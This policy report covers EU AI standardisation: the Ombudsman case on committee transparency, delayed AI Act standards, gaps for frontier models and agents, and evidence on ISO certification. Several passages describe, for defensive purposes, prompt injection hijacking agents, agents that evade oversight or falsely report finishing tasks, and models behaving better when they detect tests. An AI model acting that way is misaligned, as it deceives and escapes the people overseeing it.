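Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the *James Elliott* judgment had established, so the Commission should make sure they are drafted openly. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and a better balance of interests, modelled on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups.

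European Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho said this seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law, under which the Commission must monitor those bodies' work in detail.

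In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had "several key responsibilities", but it rejected its own expert groups as a model for JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems from JTC 21, and the committee would lose their expertise.

That is a good reason not to copy the whole set of rules, but it does not justify refusing the narrower request for experts' affiliations, because publishing that an expert works for IBM would not exclude the expert. The Commission also warned that disclosure might affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. This is plausible for draft texts, which resemble the product the standards bodies sell, but much less plausible for a list of employers.

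The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard gains legal effect only when the Official Journal cites it. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho replied that the EU's Court of Justice had left the matter open. In *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court had dealt with finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, and asked for a meeting about transparency.

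The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable, its review of finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. On 27 November she announced the outcome as a request that the Commission enhance transparency.

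The Ombudsman largely sided with the Commission on accountability and with the complainant on openness. The decision is not binding. It covers only the Commission, because the Ombudsman cannot investigate private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman also did not have to decide whether a private committee should make choices about fundamental rights, because the AI Act had already given JTC 21 that role and only legislators can take it away.

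The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law aims to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Including more small companies would make the committees less dependent on multinationals, but it would not give consumers or workers a vote. Parliament and the member states could add a duty to publish each expert's employer and each consultant's clients when they negotiate the law.

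## Whether standards keep pace with advanced AI

An international standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, while the leading AI developers release new models every few months. How much this gap matters depends on what the standard contains. A rule about keeping test records can stay useful through several generations of models, but a test for one kind of attack may be out of date before the committee votes on it.

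Procedure takes up much of the time needed to develop a standard. Under ISO and IEC rules, the usual periods for voting, comments and publication total about 44 weeks, not counting the time experts need to write the text and answer comments.

### EN 18286 and three years of new models

The European quality management standard EN 18286 took nearly 38 months from the Commission's first request to its adoption. AI changed a great deal in that time:

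| Date | The standard | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | – | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standard | – |
| September 2024 | Drafting | OpenAI previews o1, which reasons at length before it answers |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews the drafts | Anthropic previews Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss their second deadline | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
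| February 2026 | The enquiry has just closed | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | Anthropic is assessing the risks of Mythos 5 |

In early 2023, the best-known AI products mostly answered questions. By 2026, developers were selling agents that operate other software with little supervision, and were using AI for part of their own research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) quotes a critic who says Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

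EN 18286 still applies fairly well despite these changes because it deals mostly with a company's procedures. For example, a requirement to record tests applies to an agent as much as to a chatbot.

The technical content of standards goes out of date faster. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined the working drafts of the European standards as of January 2026. A systematic survey of attacks on AI agents and a list of the top ten risks from OWASP, a software security group, came out too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, and the working drafts did not yet reflect either.

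International work is not obviously quicker. ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on AI cybersecurity, finished its enquiry vote in July 2025 but became a final draft only in March 2026. Its subjects include prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack a model, and attackers could try many new versions of this technique in those eight months.

### How the European standards fell behind

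The Commission wanted all the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then the extended one in August, according to European Parliament Research. The argument over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 had taken more than a year, and the Commission's review in February 2025 had found problems throughout the drafts.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025. They adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

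| Step | Ordinary route | Accelerated route |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | A small group of already active experts finishes the six most delayed drafts |
| Role of the working group | It agrees on the text by consensus | It receives the text for information and final comments |
| After a positive enquiry vote | National bodies vote again on the revised text | CEN and CENELEC publish without a second vote |
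| Comments from the enquiry | They can change the text before publication | They wait for the next version |

Several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an account of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The accelerated drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which consensus had been hardest to reach.

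The last row of the table is the most worrying. Suppose a national body notices during the enquiry that the bias test misses people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. JTC 21 could correct the test before the final vote on the ordinary route, but on the accelerated route a positive vote would send the faulty test to publication. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could gain a presumption of conformity by passing a test with a known fault.

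The Commission could refuse or restrict the citation, and JTC 21 is supposed to begin the next version immediately after publication. But that version has to go through its own enquiry, so the fault could easily last a year.

The case for the measures is weaker than it was in October 2025, because legislators have since postponed the Act's high-risk duties. At that time the duties were due to apply in August 2026, and an imperfect standard might have served companies better than none. Everyone could also still comment at the enquiry stage. EN 18286 took about five months from the end of its enquiry to the close of its formal vote, and a similar delay to the other drafts could still fit before the new dates.

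JTC 21 also adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, ETUC (2025) reported from the committee's plenary in Copenhagen. Even so, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the AI Act on 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. It had gone through the ordinary formal vote. CEN and CENELEC now seem likely to miss their end-of-2026 target for at least some of the accelerated drafts.

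### How late standards moved the law

The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Its recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, attribute the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance partly to the "delayed preparation of standards" and partly to member states' delays in setting up their authorities and assessment systems.

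| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that suitable standards or other support were available, Nannini and colleagues explain. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if JTC 21 has not finished.

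For some products, the delay will have a lasting effect. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain on the market for years under the old rules. Job applicants would have had more protection from the same software under the original timetable.

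The European Union's legislators also asked for more standards to help companies that have to meet both the AI Act and another product law. The Commission is to request them "without undue delay", but they should build on harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet.

### The drafts still unfinished

Nine of the ten subjects in the Commission's request still lack a harmonised standard. The drafts below come from the lists of Portail Qualité and Nannini and colleagues:

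| Subject | Main text |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | Drafts on particular technologies, such as prEN 18281 on computer vision |
| Robustness | Originally planned, with accuracy, for the second part of prEN 18229 |
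| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | A separate draft |

At the start of 2026, only one of the main standards, the quality management draft, had been through a public enquiry. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace its request, which expires on 28 February 2027, if JTC 21 is to finish the rest under it.

### What formal standards cover at the frontier

None of these drafts is specifically about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. International bodies have done somewhat more:

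| Subject | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon | No known formal standard | No announced project |
| Loss of control | ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated systems | ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight |
| Model evaluations | ITU Recommendations on benchmarking and assessing foundation models | ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming |
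| AI agents | ITU requirements for agents | A revision of ISO/IEC 22989 that may define agents; ITU's roadmap for agentic AI |

A developer would almost certainly not find an ISO, IEC or European standard on testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons. The first row is still not certain, because an inventory with hundreds of entries may contain a relevant national document.

The entries on loss of control are also less relevant than they sound. In engineering, controllability means that a person or another system can take over from a machine, as a driver takes over from an automated car. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI mean a model that hides what it is doing or evades its supervisors. A stop button helps against such a model only if someone notices the problem in time and the model cannot bypass the button.

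ISO/IEC 42105 has a similar limit. The draft entered its enquiry vote in November 2025 and offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, its scope presupposes a system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. An agent may take hundreds of actions between reviews.

As of April 2026, SC 42 appeared to have no publicly announced project devoted to AI agents. It has plans that cover how agents manage data, but data management is a small part of the problem.

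### Gaps for AI agents

The AI Act does not mention agents, but its definition of an AI system includes them. Nannini and colleagues expect the European standards to address two of the main dangers, that an agent might access things its user is not allowed to and that it might evade human oversight.

In both cases, they argue, the protection has to be outside the model. A model told not to delete emails may still delete them after a prompt injection, so a company that wants an agent to summarise emails should give it a connection that can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything. Oversight also has to be outside the model, because training may have rewarded the model for avoiding supervision, even if nobody intended this.

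Nannini and colleagues identify three dangers that the standards do not cover. All three could arise if the company with the hiring software turned it into an agent that reads applications, ranks applicants and sends out rejections:

- **Agents that delegate to other agents.** The hiring agent passes the applications to a second agent from another supplier. Each company has assessed its own system, but nobody has assessed the combination.
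- **Memory that builds up over time.** The agent remembers which applicants recruiters turned down and gradually ranks people with career breaks lower. It no longer behaves like the system that the company tested.
- **Tools the agent finds for itself.** The agent connects to an online background-check service that did not exist when the company tested it. The supplier of that service has almost no duties under the Act.

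The number of possible actions makes testing harder still. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> paths. With 20 tools and five steps, that is:

20<sup>5</sup> = 3,200,000 paths

A laboratory that tested 1,000 paths a day would need almost nine years to test them all, and one extra tool would add nearly 900,000 paths. Testers can use a sample instead, which should reveal common failures but may miss a rare and serious one.

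Records can be unreliable too. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not. A logging standard therefore has to require an independent record of what happened, because a log based on the agent's own account would preserve such false reports.

They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. This follows from the Act and does not depend on the unfinished standards. Their account of the drafts is harder to check because confidentiality rules prevented them from quoting most of the texts. They instead described each draft's scope and inferred from the Act what it would have to contain. JTC 21 may also have changed the drafts since January.

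### What fills the gap

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in less than ten months, between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. EN 18286 took about four times as long.

The code covers subjects that formal standards do not. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as a company does under ISO/IEC 42001.

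Signing the code is voluntary. Most large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Nannini and colleagues list the code as creating a presumption of conformity, but the European Union's legislators confirm in the Omnibus that such codes do not. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal act, on the grounds that its legal effect is limited.

**Companies' own safety frameworks** cover particular models in more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also lists weaknesses in the argument: models might have more hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than testers realise.

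A company can update its framework as soon as its models change, but it can also weaken the framework. The August report includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but does not stop them from revising those frameworks.

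In January 2026, **NIST** asked for information on securing AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The questions covered prompt injection, corrupted data, specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose), and how to identify agents and manage their access to other systems. NIST had earlier published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. This work could feed into standards, but none of it is a standard.

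**Government AI safety institutes** test advanced models, sometimes before release. In 2024 the researcher Kristina Fort proposed that they help write international standards for frontier AI. The institutes had technical staff, government backing and contacts abroad that few national standards bodies could match on this subject. Fort considered limiting the work to like-minded countries, adding China to that group, or opening it to all countries.

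Little of this has happened formally. The institutes set up an international network in November 2024 and ran joint tests, which can show whether laboratories in different countries get similar results. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No published ISO, IEC or European standard on frontier AI appears to have come from an institute. The closest results so far are NIST's agent initiative and Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, though a national standards body could have made that proposal without an institute.

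### The case for waiting

A standard could lock in the wrong evaluation method if the methods are still changing. The best evidence that they are changing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

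The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A deeper investigation might have resolved some of the reviewers' doubts.

METR's work on a different risk suggests that more access does not resolve every question. The risk is that AI could automate research and development, which could make AI progress much faster. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

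METR saw extensive private data for the November work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

This is a serious obstacle for a formal standard, which can contain only verifiable requirements. A standard could not require a developer to stop at a certain threshold if expert reviewers with extensive access could not tell whether a model had crossed it.

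*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar argument. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity but works with METR, so this support is not entirely independent. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Companies do not even have a shared picture of how large the risk is, what each of them does about it and how well that works.

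Cotra nevertheless expects the world to need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence first. Competitors could then try one another's methods, and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

### What a committee could standardise now

The argument for waiting applies mainly to measures of overall risk. An assessor could already check some narrower requirements, several of which follow from the work of METR and of Nannini and colleagues:

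| Possible requirement | Could an assessor check it now? |
|---|---|
| An agent that summarises emails has no permission to send them | Yes, from its access settings |
| The developer regularly saves a record of the agent's tools and memory | Yes, from the records |
| An outside reviewer discloses what access it had and whether its findings depend on redacted evidence | Yes, from the published review |
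| The risk of losing control of the model is below a stated level | No agreed method exists |

METR's own reviews show how the third requirement could help. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. In November, it could redact private information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Readers need to know these terms to judge how much to trust a favourable review, and a standard could require every reviewer to state them in the same way.

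ISO and IEC could publish such requirements as a faster document type, such as a Publicly Available Specification or a workshop agreement. NIST's "zero drafts" could also give committees a text to start from. These options save time, but experts still have to agree on the content. ETSI's group on securing AI, for example, took more than five years to produce its baseline specification.

Nannini and colleagues warn that the first European standards will set precedents for interpreting the Act that will be hard to reverse in later revisions. They see this as a reason to fill the gaps in the standards for AI agents quickly, but it is also a reason to leave out tests that may turn out to be wrong.

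It is probably best to standardise access controls, records and disclosure now, and to leave risk thresholds until evaluators can agree on how to measure the risks. At the usual pace, a full international standard on AI agents proposed in December 2026 would appear between June 2028 and December 2029. A short specification on permissions and logs could come sooner, and developers could test it on the agents they already sell.

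## Whether organisations adopt standards, and what changes when they do

Several large AI companies hold certificates for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. No reliable worldwide count of these certificates appears to be public, and no known study shows that certified developers cause less harm. The best evidence on what certification changes comes from older quality and environmental standards. It suggests modest improvements, and the clearest were in an industry that regulators were already inspecting.

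### Counting the certificates

ISO publishes a yearly survey of certificates for its main management standards. GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) gives the 2024 results for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

A count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates made in the same way as ISO's survey would not necessarily be reliable. Mesopartner, a consultancy, notes that important certifiers in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere did not take part in the survey for 2019, so the total can change because certifiers join or leave. Some certifiers also reported certificates when ISO had asked for sites, so a company with one certificate and ten offices could count as one or as ten.

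GlobalSTD says the 2024 figures come from the certificate database of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covers many standards. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, credits a new IAF rule with filling the database. But Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, tells certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that they do not have to use it. DAkkS's rules let a certifier publish a client's data without a specific request only if the data is outside security-critical areas and the client has agreed to this in its contract. A count based on the database could therefore miss some German certificates.

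The number of certifiers is growing. In March 2026, BSI became the first certifier to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026). A few months earlier, it had described the market for AI certification as "becoming crowded". A Taiwanese certifier applied to ANAB, the American accreditation body, in November 2025 and is on its list of applicants. Certifiers go where they expect business, so their growing number suggests demand, but it does not show how many clients they have.

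Surveys of organisations suggest how many might have a reason to adopt an AI standard, but not how many have adopted one. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports that one in five EU enterprises used AI in 2025. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation were using AI.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

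The trade site AI CERTs reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft announced certificates within four months of one another, beginning in late 2024, and that Anthropic and the security company Darktrace soon followed. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* instead calls Anthropic's January 2025 certificate the first, and lists IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport after it.

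ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, in July 2025, 19 months after that standard. The earliest certificates, including Anthropic's, predate these rules. Their certifiers had only the general requirements for auditing management systems and their own knowledge of AI to rely on.

A company's name on a list of certified companies does not show what its certificate covers. Google Cloud's certificate, for example, may not cover Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most advanced models.

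The certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company, shows why the wording of the scope matters. It covers the "use" of AI to support software development, product improvement, consulting and internal processes. That describes a company that works with AI tools, so a customer who wanted assurance about an AI feature in one of its products would have to ask whether the scope includes it. The certificate also states that it does not authorise product labelling.

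A company's publicity can claim more than its certificate establishes. In *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System*, the advertising company Integral Ad Science announced that its certification now covered the use of AI in two named products. It told customers that the certification demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent", but an audit of a management system does not establish that this use is safe.

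### Why companies certify

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash compared voluntary standards to clubs. They studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and argued that firms pay to join because membership gives them a reputation they could not get by taking the same steps alone. Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside a factory, so they rely on the certificate. One factory manager flew an ISO 14001 flag, and Ford required its suppliers to be certified.

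Much the same reasons apply to AI:

- **Customers.** AI CERTs reports that buyers of cloud services now ask for proof of certification before they accept a supplier.
- **Public buyers.** US procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an expected baseline, according to Dhiman. A company that already follows it has done part of the work for ISO/IEC 42001.
- **Market access.** A company that sells high-risk systems in the EU has a reason to follow harmonised standards, although ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.
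- **Liability.** A certificate may help a company show that it took reasonable care. But Colorado, whose 2024 law offered a defence based on ISO/IEC 42001, repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes.
- **Insurance.** An insurer could charge certified companies less if they had fewer claims. It first needs enough claims to compare, and AI has a short record.

In a 2025 survey of 861 users of standards, quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting them, while legal compliance and suppliers' requirements justified their everyday use, according to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*. The respondents already used standards, and most were small or European organisations. Companies that had decided against standards might have given quite different answers.

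The reputational benefit also shrinks as a club grows. Once every cloud provider holds a certificate, the certificate no longer distinguishes one from another, and a provider gains little by doing more than the minimum.

Audits also carry a risk for firms, because they can uncover violations. About 25 American states gave some legal protection to firms that promptly disclosed and corrected environmental violations found in audits. But in Potoski and Prakash's data, factories in those states were out of compliance about six percentage points more of the time than factories in other states. The protection may not have caused the difference, but lawmakers who want to encourage AI audits in the same way should check what happens to compliance.

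### Models that nobody buys

The club theory helps explain why Cihon expects little market pressure on research that is far from becoming a product. A certificate is worth paying for if outsiders reward the organisation that holds it, but few outsiders know what an unreleased model can do or how its developer uses it.

A laboratory might train a model and use it only to write code for its next model. An insurer may not know the model exists, and product liability law would not apply because the model is not a product. The laboratory could also obtain a certificate for its public chatbot that excludes the internal model, without losing sales.

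A large business customer or an investor could still insist on a certificate that covers the whole company, and staff may care about safety for its own sake. But each of these pressures depends on someone asking about work they cannot see, and a laboratory in close competition with others has a strong reason to spend its engineers' time on other work.

### What compliance costs a small company

For companies that do sell AI products, cost is a more common obstacle. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 employees. They included Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, and Helsing, a defence company. The organisations gave these estimates for the EU AI Act:

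| Who gave the estimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| AI providers | About €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the managers' time |
| A medical technology company | More than €200,000 for certification |
| Legal technology companies | €200,000 to €300,000 a year |

A company with 20 employees that spends €100,000 a year pays €5,000 per employee, while one with 4,000 employees could spend €1 million and pay €250 per employee. A summary of the study, *Making digital regulation work*, gives a higher starting point for small and medium-sized firms, about €200,000 a year.

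These are forecasts made before most of the standards were finished, so nobody could have known the real cost of following them. The sample is small, and the authors are not neutral. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, while Jäck works for the policy institute of a venture capital firm. Start-ups and their investors benefit from lighter rules, though a testing company may benefit from stricter ones.

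The time estimates are perhaps more reliable, because some interviewees had already adopted other standards. They typically needed 12 months for a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, even with outside help. Companies in regulated fields were less daunted. One health care provider expected an easier transition because it already had procedures for medical device law and data governance.

The firms asked for at least two years to adapt, guidance built around examples, clear information about costs, and separate compliance routes for small companies. Kilian and colleagues also recommended subsidies, free early access to drafts, and far fewer standards than the roughly 35 then planned. They wanted the Act's high-risk duties delayed by at least a year. Legislators have since postponed those duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring.

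They also recommended standards with thresholds. One manufacturer could document its development process but did not know which ways of validating its system's performance would be acceptable. A fixed test with a pass mark would have settled that. Critics of process standards want pass marks to protect the public, and this manufacturer's difficulty suggests that some companies would also find them cheaper to follow.

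### ISO 9001 and injuries at work

Economists have studied what happens to companies after they adopt ISO 9001, a quality management standard, but no comparable research exists on AI companies that adopt a standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all, and compared what happened to the businesses and their workers.

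Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The commercial benefits were clearer than the safety benefits, which is unsurprising because ISO 9001 helps firms win customers and is not designed to prevent injuries. Matching also cannot remove every difference between adopters and non-adopters. A company with unusually good managers may be more likely both to adopt ISO 9001 and to thrive without it.

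The study gives reason for caution about ISO/IEC 42001, which uses the same kind of management system. A certificate could help an AI company grow without making its products much safer. But the AI standard requires companies to assess harm to other people, so it could affect safety more than ISO 9001 does. It could also affect safety less, because an employer is likely to know when a worker is injured, and the worker can file a claim, while an applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software may never find out.

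### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001 is a closer comparison because it concerns harm to people outside the company. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified facilities would mislead if cleaner facilities were more likely to get certified. The study therefore used a two-step model. The first step estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, based on its size, emissions, past compliance, inspections and location. The second estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for the factors that influenced whether a facility got certified.

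Certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points. Over the 24 months, that is:

0.0768 × 24 ≈ 1.8 months

This effect is substantial, given that the average facility was out of compliance for about 2.7 months. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about a week to nearly three and a half months. The model also assumes that a factory's earlier emissions affected its later compliance only by changing how likely it was to certify, though the result did not depend on this assumption alone.

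In a companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did. The result held after they accounted for past emissions and the reasons for joining.

Other research has found less benefit from ISO 14001. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied American makers of transport equipment and found promising results for pollution released on site by large firms, but not for small firms or for pollution released elsewhere. Another version of the paper, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, lists four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. Potoski and Prakash acknowledged in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that the debate continued.

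The favourable results come from American factories that regulators already inspected and could fine, and whose violations they recorded. AI mostly lacks such oversight. Factories that had been inspected more often were also more likely to certify. The standard may have worked largely by helping managers meet rules that regulators enforced. An AI developer with no inspector and no equivalent of an emissions register has less reason to make its management system effective, and researchers have less data to check whether it is.

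### Certificates without change

Potoski and Prakash also explain how a firm could join ISO 14001 and carry on as before. Any firm may join, even one with a poor record. Members commit to complying with the law but do not have to prove that they have improved, and they face no clear penalty for falling short. Nemati and colleagues add that heavy polluters may certify to reduce public pressure and inspections, in which case certification could have little effect on pollution or even make it worse.

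Other voluntary environmental programmes in the United States had mixed results, according to the research that Potoski and Prakash review:

| Programme | Result |
|---|---|
| The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals | Releases of the targeted chemicals fell significantly |
| Responsible Care, run by the chemical industry's association | No apparent improvement in members' emissions |
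| A government climate programme for electric utilities | Members cut carbon dioxide no more than non-members |

Responsible Care is the most instructive of these because, like ISO 14001, it relied on management systems. The industry association threatened to expel members that consistently fell short, but members' emissions still did not improve. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits made the difference for ISO 14001, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be worth more than a company's own statement that it follows the standard.

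### The PIP breast implants

Outside audits can fail too. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), acting as PIP's notified body under EU law. PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. French regulators discovered this at an inspection in March 2010. By then, around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants. A court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

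TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never checked the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. It also never had the implants examined.

Patients sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A French appeal court later found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's new 2017 medical device law requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

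The PIP case shows what an audit of documents can miss, but because it involved deliberate fraud, it does not show how often certified companies break the rules. An AI company could deceive an auditor more easily than PIP did, because it can replace a model in minutes and has no physical materials to hide. It could also mislead an auditor by accident, if its model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

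The remedies apply fairly well to AI. An auditor could run unannounced tests on the version of an AI company's system that customers use, and compare the company's records with independent logs. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not currently focus on such checks.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could find out whether certification makes AI products less harmful, at least for products that many companies sell. The small companies that want subsidies offer an opportunity. If a government had money for only some of them, it could choose the recipients by lottery, which would remove the main weakness of the ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 studies. For hiring software, the trial could work like this:

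1. Researchers recruit companies that want ISO/IEC 42001 certification but have not yet paid for it.
2. Independent testers send each product pairs of job applications that differ only in one respect, such as a career break. The companies do not see them in advance.
3. A lottery decides which companies receive a subsidy for certification.
4. The testers repeat the exercise after one and two years on the version that employers use, without knowing which companies won.
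5. The researchers compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners that never obtained a certificate.

The last step matters because the winners that finish the process will probably be better run than those that don't, so comparing only the finishers with the losers would bring back the bias that the lottery removed.

Counting complaints would be a poor substitute for the tests. Under ISO/IEC 42001, companies provide a way to report harm, so certified companies might record more complaints even if they caused less harm.

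The trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of uncertified products fail the test and certification reduces this to 20%. If every winner certified and no loser did, researchers would need about 290 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the subsidy only raised the share of certified companies from 10% to 60%, they would need about 1,200 in each. Few countries have that many makers of hiring software. The researchers could include several kinds of product, or measure how much each product's error rates changed rather than only whether it passed.

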